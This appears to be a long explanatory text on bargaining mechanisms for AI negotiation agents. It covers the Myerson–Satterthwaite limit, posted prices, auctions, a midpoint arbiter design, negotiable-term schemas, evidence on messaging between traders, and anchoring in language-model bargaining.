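The camera sale shows why a subsidy is needed. The buyer has no reason to understate his $100 limit if he pays the lowest figure he could have stated and still got the camera, which is the seller's $60. By the same reasoning, the seller should receive the buyer's $100. Somebody has to supply the missing $40. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate the smallest average subsidy that any payment rule would need, and it is above zero whenever the conditions hold. The parties could cover it themselves by paying a fee in advance, but those with little to gain would then stay away. An earlier mechanism by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet is fully efficient without a subsidy because it leaves some participants expecting a loss.

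The conditions matter in practice. If everyone knows that the seller will accept as little as $70 and the buyer will pay up to $80, the ranges of their possible limits do not overlap, and a posted price of $75 always produces a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the ranges overlap but most values in them are impossible. The seller's limit is either 1 or 4, and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's limit is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces a deal in that case.

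The theorem also assumes that both sides pursue their own gain. If two agents always reported their limits honestly, the midpoint rule would be fully efficient, and the only open question would be why their principals accepted that honesty.

### One market under several rules

The surplus the parties must lose depends on the rules and on which values are likely. In the standard example, each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other's, where 1 might stand for $100. Half of all pairs can gain from trade, and those pairs gain 1/3 on average, so the largest possible average surplus across all pairs is 1/6, or $16.67. The smallest subsidy that would achieve it is also 1/6.

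Suppose a platform fixes the price at 1/2. The buyer accepts if his limit *b* is above 1/2, and the seller accepts if her limit *s* is below 1/2, so a quarter of pairs trade. When a pair trades, each side gains 1/4 on average. Over all pairs, the average gain is 1/16 for each side, and the total of 1/8 is 75% of the maximum.

If the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer instead, she chooses a price *p* to maximise (*p* − *s*)(1 − *p*), her gain from a sale times the chance that the buyer accepts. The best price is (1 + *s*)/2. The total is again 1/8, but the seller gets 1/12 and the buyer gets 1/24.

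A third possibility is the sealed-bid midpoint rule, which economists call a split-the-difference double auction. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which both sides shade their figures, with the seller asking 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bidding 2*b*/3 + 1/12.

The seller's formula comes from weighing a better price against the risk of losing the sale. Buyers' bids are spread evenly from 1/12 to 3/4. If the seller's agent raises its ask *a* by one cent, it earns half a cent more when the bid is above the new ask, which has a probability proportional to 3/4 − *a*. If the bid falls between the old ask and the new one, the seller loses a sale worth *a* − *s*. The expected gain and loss balance when (3/4 − *a*)/2 = *a* − *s*, which gives the formula above. The buyer's formula is derived the same way.

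With these figures, the parties trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average surplus is 9/64, or 84% of the maximum. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other rule does better in this market without a subsidy.

They also work out how a broker would maximize his profit if the parties could trade only through him. He would charge the buyer *s* + 1/2, pay the seller *b* − 1/2, and arrange a trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Both sides would report honestly, but half the possible surplus would be lost, and the broker would keep half of the rest.

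| Rule | Pairs that trade | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 25% | 1/16 | 1/16 | 75% |
| Seller's take-it-or-leave-it offer | 25% | 1/24 | 1/12 | 75% |
| Split the difference | 28% | 9/128 | 9/128 | 84% |
| Profit-seeking broker | 12.5% | 1/48 | 1/48 | 50% |

The rules also lose different deals. The midpoint rule loses only deals worth less than $25, because with a larger surplus the buyer's bid still exceeds the seller's ask after both have shaded. A fixed price of $50 can lose a deal worth almost $50, such as one between a buyer at $100 and a seller at $51. It also loses the camera sale, because the seller will not go below $60. If this seller made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, she would ask $80 and the buyer would accept. Under the midpoint rule she would ask $65 and he would bid $75, for a price of $70. The broker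 would refuse to arrange the sale.

A seller who can commit to a final price gains more by doing so (1/12) than by splitting the difference (9/128), although the buyer and seller together gain less. Such a seller has no reason to split the difference, the more efficient rule, unless required to.

The 84% also depends on both sides using the formulas. The same rule has many other equilibria. In the worst, every seller asks $100 and every buyer bids $0, and neither can do better by changing alone. But *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments with human subjects, who captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as the linear formulas predict. Language models may shade more than people do, or less.

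### Prices that no report can change

Under the midpoint rule, an agent's best figure to submit depends on what the other side is likely to submit, so an agent that forecasts better gets a better price. A fixed price removes this advantage. If a platform sets the camera's price at $80, the buyer's agent should accept when its limit is $80 or more and refuse otherwise, whatever the seller's agent does, which economists call a dominant strategy. Lying can only make the agent miss a good deal or enter a bad one, because its report can't change the price.

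Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, proved that posted prices are essentially the only way to give one buyer and one seller each a dominant strategy, provided that the seller receives everything the buyer pays and neither side can end up worse off. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extended the result to bargaining over several goods and quantities, as long as the outcome is not random. Other mechanisms become possible if the buyer may pay more than the seller receives, and Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, gave one that produces more gains from trade than any posted price.

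The result applies to prices that neither side controls. An ordinary shop chooses its own price and has to guess what customers will pay, so only the customer's agent has a dominant strategy. A platform that wants both sides to have one must take the price from somewhere else, such as last month's sales of the same model.

A poorly chosen price reduces efficiency. In the uniform market, a fixed price *p* yields an average surplus of *p*(1 − *p*)/2, so efficiency falls from 75% at $50 to 48% at $20. Drawing the price at random would reassure parties who suspect the platform of favouring one side, but average efficiency is only 50% if every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely.

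However, the designer needs little information to avoid the worst losses. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that if the seller's median limit is below the buyer's, any fixed price between the two medians secures at least half the possible gains on average. At such a price each side agrees at least half the time, so the other gets at least half of what it would gain if its partner always agreed.

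Fixed prices suit goods with many recent sales and little variation, such as printer paper. For a used camera of uncertain condition, the platform would have to guess the price, and neither agent could correct it.

### Letting buyers compete

When several buyers want the camera, their competition can set the price. In a second-price auction, each buyer's agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed this rule and its counterpart for purchasing, in which the lowest bidder wins the contract and receives the second-lowest bid.

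Suppose three buyers value the camera at $100, $85 and $70. If all bid honestly, the first wins and pays the second-highest bid, $85. Bidding $90 would not have lowered his price, because his own bid does not set it, and bidding $84 would have lost him the camera and a gain of $15. If the second buyer bid $110 to make sure of winning, she would pay $100 for a camera worth $85 to her. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy for every buyer, as long as the auctioneer does not invent a second bid.

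The guarantee does not cover the seller, who may set a minimum price and has a reason to set it above her true $60. A minimum of $90 would earn her $5 more in this auction but would lose the sale if the first buyer dropped out. With only one buyer, the minimum is a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Buyers must also know what the item is worth to them. If they are unsure about the battery, each could learn something from the others' bids. A sealed auction hides those bids, so the listing has to answer such questions in advance.

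*Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) compares the value of competition with the value of bargaining skill. Suppose the seller has no use for the camera and a buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. With a single buyer, the best she can do is demand $50 and walk away if he refuses. He accepts half the time, so she earns $25 on average. If she finds a second buyer, she can hold an auction with no minimum price, raising the price until one buyer drops out. She earns the lower of the two limits, which averages $33.33.

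This is a special case of a general result. An auction with *N* + 1 bidders and no minimum price earns the seller more on average than any negotiation with *N* bidders, even if she can make binding threats. Bulow and Klemperer prove this using a buyer's marginal revenue, a measure from monopoly theory that here equals twice his limit minus $100. A seller's average earnings equal the average marginal revenue of whoever gets the camera, counted as zero if she keeps it. With one buyer and a minimum price of $50, she therefore earns, on average, the larger of his marginal revenue and zero, while with two buyers and no minimum she earns the larger of their two marginal revenues. The second buyer's marginal revenue averages zero, but it is sometimes well above zero, and when it is below zero it doesn't reduce her earnings if the first buyer's is higher. Replacing the fixed zero with the second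 buyer's marginal revenue therefore raises her average earnings.

The proof assumes that bidders resemble one another, have independent information, and all value the item at least as much as the seller does. The last condition matters most for an open marketplace, because agents that are only collecting price information add nothing, however many there are. In the two-buyer example, the extra bidder has to be serious at least 75% of the time to be worth more to the seller than the right to set a minimum price.

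A seller also should not bargain with some bidders first and keep the auction as a fallback. Bidders who know that an auction will follow have no reason to offer more than they expect to pay in it. Bulow and Klemperer apply this to company takeovers. In 1993 the film company Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom on terms that would have made a rival purchase expensive, although it knew that QVC wanted to bid. The Delaware courts sided with QVC, which had argued for an auction.

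Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, use data from used-car sales to measure bargaining power as a party's payoff as a share of what it could have earned by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Buyers and sellers had similar power on average, but sellers had much more where buyers competed strongly.

All this concerns the seller's revenue, but an auction can also be inefficient. When bidders must spend money to take part, for example on inspecting the goods, an auction can attract too many of them. Bulow and Klemperer (2009), in *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, found that it is always more efficient to let potential buyers decide one after another whether to enter. An early bidder can then deter later ones with a high bid, which saves them the cost of entering but usually leaves the seller with less. Software agents can submit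 a bid for almost nothing, so this objection matters little for standard goods, though it still applies to goods such as a used machine that an engineer has to examine.

Even the double auction becomes fairly safe from strategic bidding when there are several buyers and several sellers. Each additional trader on either side leaves less room for traders to shade their offers, because someone else is ready to take the trade. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2015) studied a version in which a buyer's bid sets the price and concluded that strategic behaviour has little effect on efficiency even in small markets.

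### An arbiter that splits the difference

A program can apply any of these rules. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), by Cognizant's chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, describes a design that uses the midpoint. In its demonstration, language models look for travel deals, but conventional code sets the binding price.

The process has four steps:

1. The buyer's side creates a mandate that cannot be changed later. It states the product and a private spending ceiling.
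2. Each seller's software submits a sealed floor price. The language model does not choose the number.
3. The arbiter takes the buyer's ceiling or the seller's catalogue price, whichever is lower. If the floor is no higher than this figure, the arbiter offers the midpoint of the two, rounded down to a whole cent. Otherwise it returns "NO_AGREEMENT".
4. The consumer approves or declines the offer. Only after approval does the system hold the money, confirm availability and issue a receipt.

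In Cognizant's example, a travel package has a catalogue price of $1,050, the seller's floor is $910 and the buyer's ceiling is $1,000. The price is the midpoint between the floor and the ceiling, $955. With a ceiling of $900 there is no agreement, because the buyer's limit is below the seller's floor. The midpoint is the Nash bargaining solution, which Zeuthen's rule also reaches.

Unlike free-text bargaining, the design keeps the binding numbers out of the chat, so neither language model can reveal the limit in conversation, invent a concession or talk the other into one. The same inputs also always give the same price, which makes disputes easier to settle.

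But the price maximises the product of the true gains only if the stated limits are true, and both sides have a reason to misstate them. If the buyer's real ceiling is $1,000 but he states $930, he pays $920 and saves $35. If he states $900, there is no deal, and the two sides lose a combined gain of $90. The seller faces the same choice. If the buyer is honest, a stated floor of $980 would raise the price to $990. This protocol is the split-the-difference double auction with a cap at the catalogue price, and it has the same incentives.

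The incentive is strong. Suppose the buyer thinks that the seller's floor is equally likely to be anywhere from $800 to $1,000 and that the seller will report it honestly:

| Stated ceiling | Chance of a deal | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (honest) | 100% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $933 (best for the buyer) | 67% | $66.67 | $22.22 |

A buyer who shades its bid gains a third more, but the two sides together lose about $11 on average. They lose more if the seller shades too.

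Cognizant acknowledges that the arbiter has no safeguard against misreporting. The design stops the agents from filling in the mandate directly, which prevents a language model from being too generous. But somebody still has to choose the numbers, so a consumer who understands the rule can understate their ceiling, and a seller can program its software to overstate its floor.

The price also reveals the other side's limit. A buyer who stated a limit of $1,000 and received an offer of $955 can work out that the seller's minimum was $910, because $955 is halfway between the two. He is free to decline the offer, and if he could then open a new negotiation with a ceiling of $910, he would pay exactly the seller's minimum. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a later hotel-booking demonstration that blocks the simplest version of this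 tactic by restricting repeated negotiations over identical booking conditions. A buyer might still ask about a neighbouring night at a similar rate, or use what he learned on his next trip. He would learn much less from a posted price, since an acceptance at $955 shows only that the seller's limit is no higher than that.

When several sellers compete, the arbiter could do better with a second-price rule, which chooses the seller with the lowest floor and pays it the second-lowest floor. No seller would then have a reason to overstate its floor. Suppose three hotels with similar rooms have floors of $910, $930 and $960, and the buyer's ceiling is again $1,000. The present rule handles each hotel separately and returns offers of $955, $965 and $980. A second-price rule would choose the first hotel and pay it $930. The buyer would sometimes pay more under this rule. If the other two floors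 were $980 and $990, he would pay $980 instead of $955. The rule also requires rooms that are close substitutes, or an agreed way to adjust for their differences.

With a single seller, the arbiter could take a price from past sales and ask each side only whether it accepts. Neither side could then gain by lying, but the arbiter would miss some deals that would go through at the midpoint between the two sides' stated limits.

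None of these changes would help with terms other than price. Cognizant notes that the midpoint ignores timing, quality and cancellation terms, and that any change in requirements means a new deal. A guest willing to arrive a day later for a lower rate cannot tell the arbiter that, but he can let his agent discuss it beforehand.

### How much haggling loses in practice

Whether a replacement is worth these drawbacks depends on how much ordinary bargaining loses. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) measures this loss in the American wholesale used-car market, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies and banks. Each car first goes through an auction with a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is below that price, the auction house relays alternating offers between the bidder and the seller by telephone. Larsen analysed about 265,000 of these negotiations.

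The parties' true limits are not recorded, so they had to be inferred. The auction prices show how buyers' values are distributed. The highest bid also serves as the first offer in the negotiation, and the seller's response to it sets bounds on the seller's limit. For example, a seller who accepts a bid must value the car at no more than that amount. This method requires no assumption about the parties' strategies, but it produces ranges instead of single figures.

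About 35% of the negotiations failed. In 17% to 24% of all negotiations, the parties failed to agree even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These failures cost 12% to 23% of the possible gains. *The losses from failed negotiations* (Larsen, 2019) puts the loss at several hundred dollars to more than $1,000 per car, for cars that usually sell for $6,000 to $10,000.

Private information by itself explains little of this. Larsen calculated that, with the same buyers and sellers, the best possible mechanism without a subsidy would fall short of full efficiency by only $9 to $59 per car, because the trades it missed would have little surplus. For cars sold by dealers, the actual negotiations fell short of this mechanism by $377 to $1,123. The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit was therefore a minor problem in this market, perhaps because the auction had already picked out a keen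 buyer.

The gap does not prove that a sealed-bid program would recover the lost money. Larsen suggests that the parties may have settled into inefficient bargaining habits, or that alternating offers may be inefficient however people use them. But his benchmark may also be unrealistic, since it assumes that the designer and both parties know how values are distributed. Rules used in practice have to work without that knowledge and be simple enough for people to follow.

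Some of the loss seems to come from how the negotiations are conducted. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, compared the auction-house employees who pass on the offers by telephone. The best were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst, because they helped the parties agree faster rather than pressing them to continue when they disagreed.

An intermediary can also screen for compatible parties and leave the price to them. In NegotiateAI, a marketplace described in MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade*, an algorithm compares the price, quantity, timing, location and quality that buyers and sellers have posted, and opens a negotiation only if their terms overlap. This spares the agents hopeless negotiations and still lets them bargain over what remains open, but a party that overstates its demands may never get to negotiate. Agents can also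 fail to find a deal they know is possible, as GPT-5.1 did in the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues.

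## Writing the list of negotiable terms

A posted price, an auction or a midpoint rule settles a single number. When agents also have to settle delivery, quantity or accessories, someone must first write the issue schema, the list of negotiable terms with the values each may take. Agents can then trade one term for another without any prose, but only if both terms are on the list.

### Two fields, then one

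Two firms lease a workshop together and have to divide 100 machine hours and 100 storage shelves. One firm makes furniture and values each hour at $2 and each shelf at $1. The other is a wholesaler and values each hour at $1 and each shelf at $2. If they split both equally, each firm gains $150, for a joint value of $300. If the furniture maker takes all the hours and the wholesaler takes all the shelves, each gains $200, for a joint value of $400.

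A structured offer can express any division with two numbers, the hours and the shelves that go to the furniture maker. Free text would add nothing, because the agents can also find the best division through offers alone. From the equal split, the furniture maker's agent can propose trading ten shelves for ten hours, which makes each firm $10 better off. Five such swaps lead to the $400 division.

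If the schema's author leaves out the shelves, the lease or some other default has to determine who gets them. The table assumes that the agents then split the hours equally, since the wholesaler has no reason to give up hours for nothing.

| Schema and default | Furniture maker | Wholesaler | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields, best trade | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| Hours only, wholesaler gets all shelves | $100 | $250 | $350 |
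| Hours only, shelves split equally | $150 | $150 | $300 |
| Hours only, furniture maker gets all shelves | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| Hours only, shelves stand empty | $100 | $50 | $150 |

With an equal default, the missing field costs the firms $100, a quarter of the possible value. A payment field would recover $50 of that and raise the joint value to $350. The furniture maker could buy the wholesaler's 50 hours for $75, since they are worth $100 to the furniture maker and $50 to the wholesaler.

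More fields also give agents more to disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), a benchmark from EPFL, pairs of models negotiated a rental agreement. When the researchers added a second issue and gave the two sides different priorities, most models found some of the extra value, but completion rates generally fell. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

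### What a schema contains

A schema for the camera sale might look like this:

```json
{
  "schema": "camera-sale-v2",
  "negotiable": {
    "total_price_cents": {"minimum": 0, "maximum": 50000},
    "spare_lens": ["excluded", "included"],
    "handover_days": {"minimum": 0, "maximum": 14}
  },
  "fixed": {
    "payment": "on handover",
    "returns": "none"
  }
}
```

The price bounds exist only to catch typing errors, so they should lie well outside any limit the parties might have. The "fixed" part lists the terms the agents cannot change. Publishing these terms lets a principal who needs a right of return see, before bargaining starts, that this form is unsuitable.

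### What agents can no longer express

No one writing the list can foresee every term. The form above includes the spare lens, but the buyer might also want an hour's lesson in using the camera, and his agent would have no way to ask for one.

The form also has no room for conditional promises. Suppose the camera is worth $100 to the buyer with a good battery and $70 with a dead one. He thinks the two equally likely, so he will pay at most the average, $85. A seller who knows her battery is good and wants at least $90 cannot sell to him, although both would gain from a sale. In conversation, her agent could ask for $92 and promise to refund $30 if the battery fails a test. The buyer would then gain $8 in either case, and the seller would expect to keep the full $92.

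Terms that interact cause less trouble if they are all on the list. An offer that restates every term can include both a lens and the adapter that makes it useful. But if different sellers own them, the buyer's agent has to buy them separately and may end up with only one. Agents also have to offer combinations one at a time to show which ones they like.

Agents can solve problems more easily when they know each other's reasons. Suppose a seller is away this week, so her agent refuses every handover date. Without a reason, the buyer's agent may conclude that she wants more money. If it learns that she is away, it can suggest that a neighbour hand over the camera.

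Asking about needs can lead the agents to a different kind of deal. Suppose the buyer wants the camera only to photograph a wedding on Saturday. The seller wants at least $60 to sell it but would lend it for the weekend for $15. If the buyer would pay $100 either way, a loan creates a surplus of $85, compared with $40 for a sale, but neither agent can propose a loan on a form that covers only sales.

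### Conditional fields and richer bids

A conditional field can handle the battery by pairing a condition from a fixed list, such as "fails capacity test within seven days", with a refund. A seller with a dead battery would keep only $62 of the $92, so her willingness to offer the refund is also some evidence that the battery works. However, someone has to run the test and enforce the refund. Conditions also make an offer harder to value, since ten independent yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 different outcomes.

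For packages, designers can borrow from combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on combinations of items. In *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* (2000), Nisan studied bidding languages, the rules for writing such bids. He describes choosing a language as a trade-off between how much it can express and how simple it is for computers and people to use.

The basic unit is an atomic bid, which offers one price for one bundle, such as $25 for the lens and adapter together. The seller can accept any combination of bids joined by OR, as long as no two include the same item, but at most one of the bids joined by XOR. A buyer who wants both a camera and a tripod can use OR. A buyer who needs one camera, and would take either of two models, needs XOR, because under OR he might have to buy both.

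XOR bids can express any set of values, as long as an extra item never makes a bundle worth less, but they can become very long. A buyer who would take any or all of ten items, each at its own price, needs ten OR bids but 1,023 XOR bids, one for every combination.

Bidders can get the effect of XOR within OR by adding imaginary goods, called phantom items, to their bids. If the buyer adds the same phantom item to his bids for both camera models, the seller cannot accept both, because only one of that item exists. Nisan proved that bidders can rewrite any mixture of OR and XOR this way without using more bids.

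Even in this language, some simple wishes take many bids to express. Endriss's lecture notes *Bidding Languages* (2009) give Nisan's example of a bidder who wants at least half of the items and does not care which. With 20 items, that takes 184,756 bids. Endriss also points out a consequence of assuming that extra items never hurt: if a buyer offers $7 for one item or $5 for that item with a second, the auctioneer may hand over both and charge $7. The buyer cannot express that the second item is a burden, such as a broken tripod he would have to pay to throw away.

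Other languages make offers shorter for particular purposes. *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions* proposes logical formulas in which any part can have its own price. A buyer could offer $60 for either of two cameras and $10 more if he gets the newer one. *Compact bidding languages and supplier selection for markets with economies of scale* describes a language that lets suppliers state conditional discounts and markups, because they cannot be expected to list a price for every combination of quantities. A supplier could offer 4% off everything once an order exceeds $5,000.

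Finding the best combination of bids gets harder as the bidding language gets richer. No known method stays fast in every case as the number of items grows. Two agents with a handful of terms can avoid this problem by sending a few alternative offers at a time, as in the shopping-mall protocol. Such a set of offers amounts to a short XOR bid.

### Typed arguments, new issues and a text field

An agent can give reasons through codes like those in Contract Net, with fields for the details. For example, the seller's agent could choose "unavailable", point to the handover field and enter the date the seller returns. Research on exchanging arguments this way, called argumentation-based negotiation, is older than language models. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2001 survey by Jennings and others that covers it alongside approaches based on game theory and on rules of thumb.

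Typed arguments prevent agents from planting instructions, but not from lying. If choosing "forbidden by law" makes the other agent drop a request, every agent has a reason to choose it. A designer should therefore require a reference that the recipient can check, such as the regulation number, or tell agents to treat the reason as an unproven claim. Questions can also be typed. A field for how long the buyer needs the camera, with the options "a few days" and "permanently", would have revealed the possibility of a loan.

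Agents could also propose adding a term during the negotiation. The simplest version uses a public catalogue of optional terms. For example, the buyer's agent proposes the catalogue entry for accessories, and that field becomes available if the seller's agent agrees. If a term is not in the catalogue, the program can refer the decision to the two principals, so that neither agent reads text written by the other.

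This takes time, and an agent could propose new issues only to use up the time available, so the rules should limit how many each side may propose. They should also specify whether the program cancels earlier offers, which lack the new field, or reads them as excluding the new item. The proposal also shows the seller's agent that the buyer wants the lens, which may raise the lens's price.

Finally, a designer can keep a text field beside the binding offer. Agents can then express anything, but the field again allows planted instructions. Whether the field is worth that risk depends on how much the text contributes.

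### What messages add between people

eBay's German site provides the closest real-world test. Until May 2016, buyers and sellers there could exchange only numerical offers. On 23 May, eBay let them add a message of up to 250 characters on its website, but not in its mobile app. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, compared about 3.3 million negotiations from the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

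About 44% of these negotiations ended in a sale. After the change, website buyers' success rate rose by 0.42 percentage points relative to that of mobile buyers. Only about 6% of the website negotiations included a message. If the change affected only those, messages raised their success rate by about 7.7 points and prevented roughly one failure in seven. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 12 points. It also depends on the assumption that website and mobile buyers would otherwise have followed the same trend, though the mobile success rate barely moved.

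Backus and colleagues could not observe the parties' limits, so they do not know how many of the failed negotiations should have succeeded. But the result suggests that a short message can save some deals and that most people managed without one. Messages were more common for expensive goods, for used or refurbished ones, and in categories such as cameras and musical instruments, where a buyer has more to ask about. Items priced at $250 or more made up 19% of negotiations with messages and 12% of all negotiations.

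The benefit grew over the first four weeks. Sellers' messages became more alike as they gained experience, and messages that resembled those of experienced sellers succeeded more often. The wording they converged on fits earlier findings that justifying a price by citing costs works well and that gushing can backfire. An agent could put a cost in a typed field, but the counterpart would still have to decide whether to believe it.

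*Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, 1989) gives a theoretical reason why non-binding talk can matter. In its model, a buyer and a seller each say whether they are keen to trade before they bid. Claiming to be keen makes the negotiation more likely to continue but weakens the speaker's position on price. A buyer who is willing to pay a high price has more to lose if the negotiation ends, so he is more willing to admit that he is keen. The statement therefore carries information, and it would fit in a yes-or-no field. However, Backus and colleagues note that such statements do not raise the limit on efficiency that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated.

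People who talk first have nevertheless exceeded that limit, which is 84% of the possible gains in the uniform market. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment in which buyers and sellers traded in a split-the-difference double auction. Subjects did roughly what the theory predicts when they couldn't communicate. They did better when they could, especially face to face, because many pairs agreed on a single price that reflected the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum, and then both entered it.

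*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* (Saran) shows that theory can account for these results if a small share of traders always tell the truth. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) describes a double auction in which the seller's cost was either 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was either 30 or 90. In theory, self-interested traders could have completed every worthwhile trade. Talking face to face raised efficiency, but some subjects misstated their cost or value, and some worthwhile trades still failed.

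Agreeing on a price takes only numbers, so a form could have a field for non-binding price suggestions. The field might not produce the same gains, because people did best face to face, which suggests that trust mattered as well as information. An agent with no reason to trust its counterpart may ignore the suggestion.

Gradual offers can also replace some of the talk. In *Experimental Evidence on Semistructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Comola and Fafchamps compared several bargaining protocols with a sealed-bid auction. The best protocol let participants bargain with several others at once. It doubled the proportion of deals because participants revealed information through successive bids. A designer who removes text should therefore be wary of also removing the rounds of offers.

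Talk can also change who benefits. *Communication in Multilateral Bargaining* reports that the member who made the proposal obtained a significantly larger share when the group could talk before dividing a sum.

### Knowing the other side's priorities

A schema with several terms creates value only if the agents trade one term for another. The workshop's $400 division depends on the furniture maker's agent giving up shelves in return for hours. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether language models make such trades.

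The agents negotiated the sale of a car. The schema had four numerical terms (price, delivery time, down payment and trade-in value) and six others (model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories). The six others alone allow 810 combinations. Each agent had private weights for the terms. In some negotiations, the prompt for one or both agents also listed which terms the other side considered critical, important or flexible.

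The main results come from Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, bargaining against itself 100 times in each condition. Scores run from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for the agent's ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
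| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller's agent knew the other side's priorities, the buyer benefited and the seller did worse. The agent often identified these priorities early and correctly in its written reasoning, but it tended to give the buyer what he wanted without asking for much in return. When the two sides disagreed on terms such as the model or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

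Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write a plan before every offer, naming one term to give up and one to ask for in return. The plans didn't make the agreements more efficient. When the agents knew each other's priorities, 20% of negotiations failed with the plan and 13% failed without it.

These failures hurt the agents' results because the researchers set each side's walk-away value equal to its worst permitted contract, so almost any contract within both sides' ranges was better than no deal. The same choice may partly explain why the sellers were soft, since an agent with such a poor alternative has little reason to hold out. Newer models might also trade terms better.

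Sharing priorities did bring agreements closer to the efficient outcomes. In the second experiment, the average distance fell from 0.084 to 0.053, on the same scale as the scores. A protocol could therefore let agents exchange rankings of the terms, but a principal should not expect its agent to benefit from what it learns. As in the chip-trading game, a conventional program would probably choose better offers than a language model.

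### Choosing the terms

A designer can build the list in seven steps:

1. Collect candidate terms from past contracts, conversations and complaints. Complaints are especially useful, because people often complain about a term that nobody discussed.
2. Separate facts from terms. The battery's age is a fact that the seller should declare and answer for, whereas a refund for a bad battery is negotiable.
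3. Look for terms that matter much more to one side than to the other, such as the workshop's shelves. These offer the largest gains from trade. If nearly everyone settles a term the same way, publish that result as a fixed term.
4. Compare each term's average benefit with its cost. If a spare lens is available in one sale in ten and adds $20 of surplus, its field is worth $2 per sale. If the longer form makes one extra sale in 100 fail, and each sale is worth $40, the field costs $0.40 per sale and belongs on the list.
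5. Give each term a unit and only as many values as the parties need. Add a condition only if someone can check whether it has been met.
6. Decide what an agent should do when it needs a term that is missing. For cheap, standard goods it can simply leave. For expensive or unusual ones, it should be able to propose a new issue or refer the matter to its principal.
7. Keep a record of the missing terms that agents and principals ask for. When a request becomes common enough to justify its cost, add the term in a new version of the schema, and let negotiations already under way finish under the old one.

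## Checking for manipulation through the offers themselves

An agent limited to structured offers still chooses its numbers and timing, and on an open platform it may also choose the name it trades under. A counterpart can use all three to get a better price, and rival sellers can use them to coordinate against a buyer. Most of these tactics leave traces in the offer log. An honest but stubborn agent often leaves the same traces, so a suspicious pattern justifies a closer look but seldom proves manipulation.

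### Extreme opening offers

Even a plainly unrealistic first offer can pull the final price towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4 bargain over an item that cost the seller between 20 and 40 units and was worth between 60 and 80 to the buyer. Across 100 games, the correlation between the first price and the final price was 0.716, where 1 would mean that a higher first price always went with a higher final one. Anchoring may not explain all of this, since a seller with higher costs has reason to ask for more and hold out for more. GPT-4 is an old model, and these agents could send messages with their prices, but Cosentino and colleagues found a similar effect with a newer model.

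The GPT-4 agents tended to propose a price close to the average of the last two offers. If both agents in the camera sale did exactly that, they would settle a third of the way from the buyer's opening bid to the seller's opening ask. If the seller's agent opened at $95 and the buyer's at $65, the next offers would be $80, $72.50 and $76.25, and the price would settle near $75. If the seller's agent opened at $125 instead and the buyer's opening bid stayed the same, the price would settle near $85, so every extra $3 on the opening ask would add $1 to the price.

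A protocol can weaken the anchor by having both agents submit sealed opening offers at the same time, but then neither can use the other's offer to judge what is realistic. A platform could also refuse opening prices far from those of recent sales. That would block a $300 asking price for an ordinary camera, but also an honest asking price for a rare one. Agents might also treat the edge of the permitted range as the new anchor.

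Bianchi and colleagues also found that buyers sometimes bid more than the seller was asking, a mistake that a program can catch. When the item was worth far more to the buyer than it cost the seller, 41% of the buyer's first counter-offers were above the asking price, compared with 11% in ordinary games. The rules can treat any bid at or above the current ask as accepting that ask.

### Waiting out a fixed strategy

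Suppose the buyer's agent opens at $60 and adds $4 a round, up to its $100 limit. If the seller's agent refuses the first ten offers, the eleventh is $100, and accepting it gives the seller the whole $40 surplus. Her agent can do this without knowing the buyer's limit, by noticing that the bids keep rising whatever it does and accepting when they stop.

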